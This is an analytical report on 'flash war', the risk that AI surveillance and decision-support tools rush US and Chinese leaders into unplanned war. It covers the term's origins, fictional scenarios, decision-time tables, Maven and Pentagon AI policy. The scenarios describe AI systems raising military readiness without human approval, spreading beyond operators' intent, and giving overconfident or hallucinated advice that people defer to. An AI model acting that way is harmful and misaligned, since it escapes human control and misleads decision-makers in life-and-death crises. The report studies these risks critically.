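# Flash War: AI Analysis, Decision Time and Over-Reliance in US-China Crises

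## What "flash war" means

A flash war is a war that starts or escalates faster than the people responsible can verify events and deliberate. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive a leading US share index down by almost a tenth within minutes. Armed forces are handing more of their surveillance, analysis and recommendations to software, and writers on military technology use the term to warn that this software could rush nuclear powers in a crisis into a war that neither had planned.

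No flash war has happened. Researchers have run many simulations, some with experienced officials as players and some with AI models as national leaders. The one reported close call between the United States and China was in spring 2026. US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report prepared with AI, according to press accounts based on unnamed sources. No public evidence shows that a US or Chinese head of government has made a crisis decision on a machine's recommendation.

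The definition compares the time leaders have with the time they need, rather than setting a number of minutes. The time they have, called decision time, runs from the first sign of a threat to the last moment at which they can still choose a response. They need enough time to verify a report and then deliberate. Verifying a report means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the report or on the system that produced it. If verification and deliberation take forty minutes and leaders have twenty-five, they will act, or hold back, on an unconfirmed report. A two-day crisis can also fit the definition if a crucial fact takes three days to establish.

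### Where the term comes from

An official use of the phrase appears in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. The primer warns that as autonomy spreads across a battlefield, militaries will have incentives to shorten the time between decision and action, and that the resulting potential for a flash war "may be highly destabilizing".

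The phrase is at least two years older than that. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, used it in April 2015 in a dispatch for The New Atlantis (2015) from UN talks in Geneva. He was describing opposing nations' armed autonomous systems reacting to each other as trading programs had in the 2010 stock market crash. He pointed out that the market recovered most of its loss, but that nuclear powers could not count on a similar recovery. The same week, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) also drew on the crash to argue that people must keep the decision to go to war.

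Paul Scharre, the other early user, is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that hacking, or unexpected interactions between autonomous systems, could produce a flash war in which conflicts spiral out of human control. Gubrud has the earliest traceable text, by ten months. It is less clear whether he coined the phrase, because he had recently made the same argument at a roundtable that Scharre hosted, and either man could have picked the phrase up from the other or from someone else there. UNIDIR almost certainly did not invent it, since the primer's notes on strategic stability cite a talk that Scharre gave at the institute in April 2016.

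All of these authors were writing about weapons, and Scharre has kept to that meaning. In a 2018 essay in Foreign Policy, he stressed that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt a runaway market. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez much the same, describing the fear that interactions could happen so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation and nobody could call a timeout.

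The meaning widened in 2018, when Price, Walker and Wiley, all serving US officers, took the phrase from UNIDIR. In *The Machine Beneath*, they applied it to a fictional US-China war in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. AI systems made recommendations and human leaders chose. Parts of this idea were older. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Stopping killer robots* (2014), Gubrud had observed that automated systems already assembled intelligence and that people sometimes followed machine-generated orders. An August 2015 essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, argued that leaders facing an opponent's "high-frequency" military AI would still be free to think through consequences, but that doing so would be inefficient or even dangerous. Price and colleagues added the name and the claim that the debate over battlefield weapons had mostly missed the problem.

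### Two routes to a flash war

The term therefore covers two mechanisms. In the first, automated systems on opposing sides respond to each other without human involvement. For example, a patrol drone classifies a manoeuvre as an attack and fires, the other side's systems return fire, and the exchange escalates before any officer understands how it began. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so neither side can predict how the two sets of systems will interact.

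In the other, people act on machine advice that they have no time to check. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives an example in which software alerts defenders that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan and proposes several responses. The commanders have only minutes, which is too little time to confirm the sighting or even consult the contingency plans, so they may rely on the software's judgment. A person formally makes the decision but contributes very little to it. If the other side's leaders then receive a machine-generated warning about the defenders' response, they face the same shortage of time.

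The rest of this report is mainly about machine advice rather than automatic fire. Requiring a person to approve every attack would do a lot to stop machines from firing at each other, but almost nothing to prevent harm from bad advice, because a person already approves every step in that case. Gubrud pointed out the weakness of human approval in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, where he replied to Scharre's proposal to keep people in battle networks as fail-safes. He wrote that it is asking a lot for people to stay calm when machines indicate an attack, and that sorting out a false alarm takes time.

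Not everyone accepts that either mechanism is a serious danger. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, objected that predictions of flash war rested on literature reviews and untested, imagined scenarios. CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. All of them faced the same crisis between two invented nuclear powers, but only one group knew how far the rival had built AI into its security institutions. In the opening round, the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and most players in both groups combined military moves with diplomatic or economic ones.

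That is useful evidence against the idea that a rival's AI makes people reckless, but with 29 players, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also varied what players knew about the other side's AI and did not test how far they would trust their own. CSIS judged that the greater risk probably lies in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis. It added that no senior leader is likely to cede all decision-making to an algorithm, which seems right. But machine advice can be dangerous even when leaders make the decisions themselves, because they may accept the algorithm's account of the facts and act on it.

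### Accident, escalation, surprise and hyperwar

Several older terms overlap with flash war, and writers on the subject often run them together.

An accidental war begins with a launch that nobody authorised or that someone ordered by mistake. In IEEE Spectrum, Gubrud uses the US Navy's 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner as his model. Human error seems to have been decisive, but the crew was also relying heavily on complex automation, under time pressure and with uncertain warnings of danger. The incident did not start a war, but one like it could. In a flash war, by contrast, every order could be authorised, deliberate and lawful.

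Inadvertent escalation is closer to a flash war. One side acts on purpose, and the other treats the act as more serious than intended. Suppose a country bombs a radar to blind its enemy's air defences, and the same radar also warns of nuclear attack. The enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) takes its title from this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems, and its Russian contributors warned that even a local conflict could grow rapidly and unintentionally into a global nuclear war. They thought politicians underrated the danger by assuming that any escalation would be deliberate. A flash war caused by bad advice would probably involve inadvertent escalation at high speed. Inadvertent escalation can also be slow, with both sides having weeks to think and still misreading each other.

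In a surprise attack, only the victim is short of time, because the attacker has planned the operation and relies on speed. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that autonomous weapons create new options for such attacks, since small, stealthy or very low-flying craft are hard to detect and could disarm an opponent. Fear of a surprise attack also makes a false warning persuasive, because a government that expects an attack has a reason not to wait for confirmation.

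"Hyperwar", or the "battlefield singularity", is a way of fighting in which combat across a whole front moves too fast for people to take part in individual decisions. Warships already have an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles when the crew could not react in time. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre imagined this kind of machine control spreading until thousands of drones on each side fought one another while commanders adjusted the general instructions, like coaches on the sidelines. He expects this to take decades. A flash war could come sooner because ordinary ships and missiles are enough for one if AI advice arrives fast and there is little time to check it.

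### Decision support and the human in the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. Some systems only sort and flag information, such as unusual ship movements in satellite images, while others rank courses of action. Even sorting can influence a decision, because a leader who sees only the flagged movements is responding to a selection that software made. Price and colleagues suggest that users will probably treat these systems the way drivers treat a map application, following it because it is normally correct even though they do not know how it found the route. Decision-support systems predate modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise US attack from indicators such as stocks in blood banks.

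The usual reassurance about such software is that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it is carried out. Scharre explained the terms to diplomats in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless its supervisor intervenes. A human out of the loop cannot intervene in time. US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons, as Scharre told Rodriguez, although many people believe it does and senior officers often talk as if it did. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be interpreted broadly.

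A person can also approve a machine's decision without really checking it. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed. The battery was in a mode requiring a person to approve each shot, and the operator approved this one. Scharre reports that an Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

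Scharre still draws a partly hopeful lesson from the case. Because people controlled each engagement, they could halt the system once they saw that something was wrong, whereas a fully automatic battery might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. This is a good argument for human control in air defence, where people can learn from one mistake in time to prevent the next. It applies poorly to a head of government considering a strike on another nuclear power, because the first mistaken approval may start the war.

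Newer decision-support tools often include a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which can produce false statements that read like accurate ones. The model writes a fragment at a time, choosing each from those it calculates are likely to come next, given the text so far and the patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. This process does not check whether the resulting sentence is true. The likely continuation is usually true if the training text or the documents the model has been given contain the answer, but it still has the form of an answer if they do not. Someone who asks what a little-known freighter is carrying may get a cargo, a port of loading and a date that are all wrong, written as confidently as an accurate report.

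Specialists call this hallucination. It is a problem for intelligence work because readers tend to take fluency and detail as signs that a writer knows the subject, and a language model can produce both when its claims are false. Developers reduce the problem by having models search for documents and cite them, which helps if someone checks them. It also helps to keep a record of the text's provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what was done to it. An analyst who can see that one sentence came from a radar operator and the next from a language model knows which to check first, but can't tell them apart if a colleague has pasted both into a briefing slide without their sources.

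## The argument that AI advice could start a war

The argument is easiest to follow in the fictional US-China war that opens *The Machine Beneath*, which the US National Defense University's journal PRISM published in November 2018. Price and colleagues narrate the war as if they were historians looking back. It takes place on 17 May 2024 and lasts less than two hours.

### The fictional war of 17 May 2024

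In the story, both countries spend the early 2020s building software that combines sensor data, intelligence reports, social media and economic figures to predict what rivals will do. The early versions work well, and Israel defeats a Syrian attack by following one system's recommendation. As tension rises in the South China Sea, the United States deploys a new system, EARS, in January 2024, before testing is complete. China deploys a counterpart, AMAS. Neither system can order lethal action, and both pass their recommendations to people. But China has connected AMAS directly to its logistics, cyber, space and power systems, so those systems can raise their readiness without anyone's approval.

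At 0435 a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship heading for an artificial island. The Chinese ship sinks with a classified package of sensors and hypersonic weapons (very fast manoeuvring missiles). At 0439 online interest in a protest against the Chinese government passes ten million hits, a threshold the government had set in advance. At 0445 a US aircraft carrier and its escorts enter the area. Vietnamese troops are already preparing for an exercise near the Chinese border, and a Malaysian hedge fund has unexpectedly cancelled an order with a Chinese oil company.

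At 0447, EARS alerts the US military command for the Pacific. Chinese cyber intrusions have jumped, automated logistics systems are starting up, Chinese satellites are making defensive manoeuvres, and power generation has surged at sites that house electromagnetic guns. By 0500, the Pacific headquarters, the Pentagon and the White House are discussing a response. At 0505, AMAS alerts Chinese military leaders to a rise in message traffic between US sensor sites, the Pacific headquarters and Washington.

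EARS then estimates that China may be considering a sudden strike on islands held by US allies, and recommends a higher state of alert to deter it. US leaders agree at 0515 and also order a show of force. AMAS classifies these moves as preparation for an attack that would drive China out of the South China Sea. It recommends striking American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases first, using a plan it has already prepared, and Chinese leaders approve at 0520.

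Seven seconds later, EARS reports a massive cyberattack and missiles that will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds. It recommends a limited nuclear strike, predicting that China will reply in kind but spare the US homeland. The prediction is correct. By 0624 the two sides have stopped fighting, and millions of people are dead.

### Accurate reports, mistaken intentions

The sensors in the story correctly detect cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and extra message traffic. The mistakes are about what the other side intends. Some of the preparations that EARS detects at 0447 are automatic, so US leaders are responding partly to steps that no Chinese leader chose. The traffic that AMAS detects at 0505 is probably US officials discussing the first alert, so their attempt to deliberate gives the Chinese a reason to worry.

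This makes verification harder than it looks. Another satellite would only have confirmed that the Chinese satellites were moving. Leaders needed evidence about intentions, and the quickest way to get it was to ask the other side. Neither system recommends making contact, and nobody in the story does so. Price and colleagues think such a recommendation would probably have prevented the nuclear exchange.

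US leaders also have much more time than Chinese leaders. They have 28 minutes between the first EARS alert and their orders, while Chinese leaders have 15 minutes between the first AMAS alert and their decision to attack. Only five of those 15 minutes come after the US orders that supposedly make the attack necessary.

### The five premises

Without the ships and the acronyms, the argument comes down to five premises:

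1. AI shortens the time in which leaders feel they must decide.
2. Checking what the AI reports does not speed up as much.
3. Leaders therefore defer to the AI's advice.
4. Each side's response becomes the other side's warning.
5. The advice leans towards escalation.

The conclusion is that two governments could end up in a war that neither had planned, even though a person approved every step.

The word "feel" in the first premise matters because an early alert can give leaders more time to check whether a danger is real. But they lose time if they believe that the rival, helped by its own AI, is about to act. AI is only one possible cause of such haste. The strategist Peter W. Singer, in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), worries more about hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre around sensors and so give less warning. He estimates that they cut the time for assessing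 a nuclear attack from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. The argument therefore does not require AI to cause the hurry, but it does require leaders to have too little time for checking. If they had enough time, bad advice might still cause a war, but it would not be a flash war.

The argument also depends on leaders deferring to the AI's advice. If they treat an unchecked recommendation as a guess and wait, the advice does no harm, however little time they have.

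The premise that responses become warnings explains how one mistake grows into a war. If they didn't, the US show of force at 0515 would have been only an expensive overreaction. Because each side is watching the other, Beijing sees Washington's precaution as a warning, and the people in charge there face the same problem with even less time. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes the related point that keeping people involved may only delay the escalation unless there is some way to halt the process on all sides.

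A bias towards escalation in the advice would make this more likely, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose both systems recommend only modest precautions. China puts missile crews on alert, the United States moves bombers to safer airfields, and China sends its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. Each step is reasonable given the one before, yet after a few steps each government has good evidence that the other is preparing for war.

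Price and colleagues call the output of their two invented systems "arguably proportional". That description seems too generous for AMAS, which recommends missile strikes on the bases of three countries in response to a show of force. The turning point of their plot does rely on escalatory advice, although they could make their argument without it.

### Would leaders really defer?

Price and colleagues expected readers to object that commanders have always looked for better ways to understand the enemy, and that no leader would leave the recommendation to software when the stakes were this high.

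Price and colleagues start their reply with research on human judgment. People tend to underestimate how likely a complex system is to fail, and they are bad at judging rare disasters. Under time pressure, they may take severe risks and become worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Price and colleagues then note that people already rely on algorithms in share trading, social media feeds and driverless cars. In one survey, 44 percent of Americans were willing to ride in a driverless car.

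The research is more relevant than the examples. No president has a record of AI-advised nuclear crises to look back on, as an investor has with thousands of trades. Without one, leaders could be more cautious, but they could also judge the system by its record on easier problems. Roughly this happens in the story, where officials trust EARS partly because its predecessors performed so well.

Price and colleagues argue that a government might field such a system before it was ready because it feared falling behind. They cite the Man Group, an investment firm that at first quarantined its trading AI because the engineers couldn't explain its trades. The firm began to use it widely after test runs consistently made money, though the engineers still couldn't fully explain it. By the time of the article, AI helped manage more than $12 billion of the firm's funds. Price and colleagues ask which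 company would be the first to give up an advantage like that. They also imagine generals telling Congress, after a defeat, that they had left an AI as good as the enemy's unused because it was still in testing. Wanting to avoid such testimony is a plausible reason for armed forces to buy and install the software, but leaders could still ignore it in a crisis.

Their remaining reason is that nobody may be able to reconstruct how the AI reached its recommendation. In the story, both governments secretly try after the war. The designers say they couldn't keep the necessary tools up to date at the pace their customers demanded, and that even these might not have explained every step. Price and colleagues contrast this with earlier miscalculations, where one could in principle ask the person responsible. They probably overstate the contrast, since people often give mistaken or self-serving accounts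 of their own decisions.

A better point is that a full explanation would take too long to help someone with fifteen minutes. The opacity also affects the other side, because deterrence depends on each government having some idea of how its rival will react. During the Cold War, US experts studied the personalities of Soviet leaders for this purpose. There is no obvious way to study a rival's secret software like this, particularly if its own designers do not fully understand it.

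Singer objects that political leaders are confident in their own judgment and would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone "blindly follow" its advice on a nuclear strike. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

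This is convincing for a leader who has already formed an opinion when the computer gives contrary advice. But the leaders in the PRISM story have had only minutes to form one, and much of what they know comes from the software. A Supreme Court nomination, by contrast, leaves weeks for argument. Singer himself observes that leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas proposed, and that many of the most dangerous US proposals in the Cuban missile crisis were made in its frantic early days. If the first idea comes from a machine, a self-confident leader may adopt it and defend it as their own.

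Singer's objection also concerns nuclear weapons, while most of the story does not. He accepts that the Chinese military wants AI as a decision aid for rapid conventional attacks. The fictional strike at 0520 is such an attack, and missiles landing on American bases would mean war even if nobody used a nuclear weapon afterwards. Singer's case is strongest against the last step, when the United States uses nuclear weapons on the advice of EARS. This is also the least developed part of the story, because Price and colleagues never show anyone in Washington making that decision.

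### What the story takes for granted

The biggest unargued assumption is that China would strike first. In the scenario, its leaders attack a nuclear-armed power and two neighbours because software estimates that a US attack is coming, and nobody asks what China would lose by waiting for confirmation. Striking first makes some sense for a government that expects to lose its forces before it can use them, but much less if those forces could survive an attack and still respond.

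Fear could override that calculation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the worries were unjustified. But they describe a general danger in an AI race, which tells us little about how Chinese leaders would behave. The scenario is also hard to believe on practical grounds. Shortly after five in the morning in Beijing, the leadership has a quarter of an hour to gather, hear the assessment and agree to attack the United States, and apparently no one asks for more time.

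Other writers have reused the plot, which can make the argument look better supported than it is, because the versions should count as one story. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) moved it to the Taiwan Strait in 2025 and gave the two systems new names. In that version, a Taiwanese coast guard boat sinks an unmanned Chinese vessel, the US system recommends a show of force, the Chinese system recommends a pre-emptive strike, and the US system then recommends a limited nuclear strike. Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* also opens with a US-China flash war lasting less than two hours, according to a review from the Arms Control Association. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moved the 2022 version to 2030.

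Johnson acknowledges that fictional scenarios rest on unfalsifiable hypotheses, and writes that his own are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not to predict. In a footnote he allows for a different ending, in which human commanders gain time to deliberate and avert the disaster. Another writer could just as well have put that ending in the main text. A scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) has a somewhat similar ending. AI hallucinations nearly cause nuclear disasters in Ukraine and Taiwan, and the shock pushes the United States and China into leading an international agreement.

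### "Artificial Escalation"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a short film in July 2023 that tells a bleaker story. In the film, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* (2023), the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command systems by 2032, partly to give commanders more time. The institute's written backstory, also titled *Artificial Escalation*, sets out the events minute by minute.

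A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwan's commanders shoot it down, choosing from options offered by a US decision-support system called TLDR. China responds with an experimental AI hacking program, which spreads further than its operators intended and gets into the US nuclear command network. About ten minutes after the drone went astray, software on both sides is raising the readiness of missile defences and nuclear forces without human approval. Later, a Chinese underwater drone self-destructs beside a US missile submarine and sinks it. The United States sabotages some of China's nuclear missiles, and Taiwan fires cruise missiles at the mainland. About an hour and a half after the first incident, China launches its remaining land-based nuclear weapons, and most of humanity starves in the years that follow.

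In the PRISM story the equipment works as designed, but in the film much of it fails or acts without approval. Because the plot mixes bad advice with machines reacting directly to each other, the film is less useful for judging what advice alone could do. It gives more detail on how people come to defer to that advice. When TLDR recommends moving to the second-highest US alert level, in circumstances far outside its training, officers accept the recommendation almost as if it were an order. The designers had also programmed TLDR to overreact in anything short of lethal action, because they assumed a human operator could always overrule it.

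The backstory's assumptions about China are more explicit than those of Price and colleagues. By 2032 China has dropped its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and adopted launch on warning, which means firing when it detects incoming missiles, before they land. Officials on both sides try to call each other, but their governments never set up reliable channels before the crisis. Taiwan's cruise missiles take at least half an hour to reach their targets, long enough to tell Beijing that they carry no nuclear warheads. But nobody has a line to Beijing, and Chinese leaders probably would not have believed the message.

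## How AI changes decision time in a crisis

The first premise of the argument is that AI shortens the time in which leaders feel they must decide. Whether it does depends on which parts of a decision it speeds up. A government facing a possible threat has to detect it, interpret it, verify the interpretation, consult advisers and allies, decide, and carry out the decision. Decision time runs out when there is only just long enough left to carry out an order. If the steps follow one another, leaders can think for as long as the earlier steps allow:

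*thinking time = decision time − (detection + interpretation + verification + consultation)*

AI helps most with detection and interpretation, because software can search satellite images, radio traffic and documents far faster than people can. It helps less with verification if the evidence has to come from another sensor or from someone abroad. Consultation is even harder to speed up, because aides have to wake a president and reach an ally by phone. Faster analysis also doesn't change a missile's flight time. The two examples below use invented round numbers to illustrate this.

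### A missile warning

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders want to be able to launch their own missiles before it lands. Sending and carrying out a launch order takes five minutes, so decision time is 25 minutes. A satellite detects the launch after one minute. Analysts need four minutes to work out what the satellite saw, and aides need another five to get the president and advisers onto a call. Radar independently confirms the launch only at minute 13, because the missile first has to climb above the radar's horizon. Now suppose AI cuts the analysts' four minutes to one.

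| | Analysts alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Interpretation is complete | minute 5 | minute 2 |
| Leaders are on the call | minute 10 | minute 7 |
| Radar confirms the missile | minute 13 | minute 13 |
| Last moment to decide | minute 25 | minute 25 |
| Thinking time before confirmation | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Thinking time after confirmation | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

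The faster analysis gives leaders three extra minutes with an unconfirmed warning. It doesn't lengthen the 12 minutes after confirmation, because the radar still can't detect the missile until it comes into range. Leaders could use the extra minutes to question the analysts and go through the options, or they could settle on a response before the radar had detected anything.

The time AI saves matters more if the weapon arrives sooner. A hypersonic missile that takes 14 minutes to arrive leaves nine minutes of decision time. Leaders would join the call a minute after that time ran out without AI, but would have two minutes left to decide with it. If the missile flew too low for radar to detect it in time, they would have to decide based on an unconfirmed report.

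Public estimates of how long a president would have to decide in a real nuclear crisis are rough. The host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, says in passing that a president would have five minutes to choose a nuclear war plan. Leaders also have some control over this deadline. If they are confident that enough of their submarines would survive an attack, they can wait to see whether any missiles land.

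### A ship that must be stopped before it reaches port

Suppose an intelligence report suggests that a freighter 40 hours from port is carrying banned weapons. The nearest warship needs 14 hours to reach the freighter and two hours to board it, so the commander has 24 hours to order the boarding. Verifying the report takes ten hours, because it depends on the next satellite pass and on officials in the port where the freighter loaded. These figures do not describe the incident of spring 2026.

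| | Analysts alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and interpretation | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Verification | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Consultation | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total before a decision | 26 hours | 17 hours |
| Decision time | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Thinking time | none (2 hours short) | 7 hours |

With AI, the commander has seven hours to spare and doesn't have to choose between cutting a step short and letting the freighter go. So in this case faster analysis reduces the need to rush the decision, provided that the commander still spends ten hours on verification.

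The commander can also gain time without AI by sending the warship before deciding whether to board. If it leaves at hour 1, it is alongside by hour 15, and the boarding order can wait until hour 38. But China may treat the warship's approach as a threat.

### What Maven speeds up

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets.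 A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Maven now also includes language models that answer analysts' questions and help them develop courses of action.

The most quoted measurement comes from Georgetown University. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that, in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that drew on more than 2,000. The comparison is about staff and does not show that the smaller cell reached a decision sooner.

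Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, repeats a press figure closer to current practice. An operator could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. If that is right, operators used the saved time to approve more targets rather than to check each one.

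The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. CSIS calls that first-day total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer cited the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days as an achievement of Maven. But planners may have picked many of the first day's targets before the war, so the pace of the bombing does not show how long anyone spent on each decision.

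In some cases, AI's speed did give people more time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of US Air Force special operations, who credited AI with cutting the delay before a threat warning reached a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who hears about a missile battery 20 minutes earlier has that much longer to avoid it. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Central Command spokesman said that AI did the initial screening, which left people free for higher-level analysis and verification.

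On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports 175 deaths, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156, including 120 children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the neighboring military base. Iran had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but US military intelligence apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it.

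That may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. A slow process can also rely on an out-of-date database. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, gave O'Connor a more careful explanation. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster.

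### The American push for speed

Pentagon policy makes speed an aim in itself. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). In it he described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend.

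Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy their systems and how long an operational cycle takes. The strategy has no matching measure of how often users catch a mistake.

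Agent Network, one of the Pentagon's seven lead projects, bears directly on a crisis with China because US Pacific Command is a partner in it. In a June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Department of War officials promised software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". They said the agents would not select or strike targets autonomously. The project was still in development at the time, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what commanders in the Pacific already have. A Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the project told Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and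 thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is already in wide use. The portal gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT, mainly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had tried it and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher official figure the same week. Both totals are far above the roughly 80,000 people who were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. Officials plan to extend the portal to the secret and top-secret networks.

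Although an office chatbot does not provide missile warning, it can help an officer write a summary faster without helping a reader check it faster, and half a million regular users can produce a lot of summaries. Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, having already moved its routine situation reports onto it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

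### What is known about China

Most of the public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, concerns plans and shows little about what Chinese headquarters have installed. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Like Hegseth, Chinese military writers hope that AI will help commanders understand a battle and choose a course of action before the enemy can.

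Purchasing records are better evidence. Harnessed Lightning, a 2021 Georgetown study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category, but the PLA and state defence firms were also buying software for intelligence analysis and command. The requests for proposals that Singer cites are weaker evidence than contracts, because an office that requests a system has not yet agreed to buy it. Neither requests nor contracts show that a theatre commander would have the software running in a crisis, let alone follow its advice.

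Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for China's Military AI Roadblocks (2024) and found that Chinese experts had their own worries about shortages of good military data, weak networks and inadequate testing. The PLA's command system may also limit how much time AI can save. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees make major decisions collectively, so consultation could remain the slow step even if AI made analysis much faster.

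In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the software that produces warnings or advice. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that the way each military is integrating AI is a well-kept secret. American planners therefore have to guess how fast their Chinese counterparts can act, and a cautious planner will probably err on the side of assuming they can act faster.

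### Does faster warning leave more time to think?

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an essay by Dennis Phua, argues that AI may not give leaders more time to decide. Sensors and software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but working out what a rival intends still takes time. Phua's example is the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. A government needs much less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret the event, so an early alert may lead it to raise readiness or send surveillance aircraft before anyone understands the situation, which gives the rival something new to interpret. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater danger, and suggests that leaders ask whether a response is visible and whether they could reverse it.

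His account of the mechanism is convincing, and the warship that sails at hour 1 is an example of it. But he offers no measurements, and he doesn't show that an early alert must produce an early response, since a government could use the extra time to wait.

Ford, a former senior US arms control official, thinks AI could help a president use a short deadline better. As he understands the present system, a president warned of a nuclear attack has a "handful of minutes" to choose from a limited menu of prepared options. Staff could hardly produce a new option in that time, such as one that spares certain targets. AI might do so, and estimate the civilian deaths as well. Ford compares AI support with what a president has today, not with an ideal process with many advisers and days of discussion. That comparison seems right for a missile warning, but not for a crisis at sea, where a day of discussion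 is often possible.

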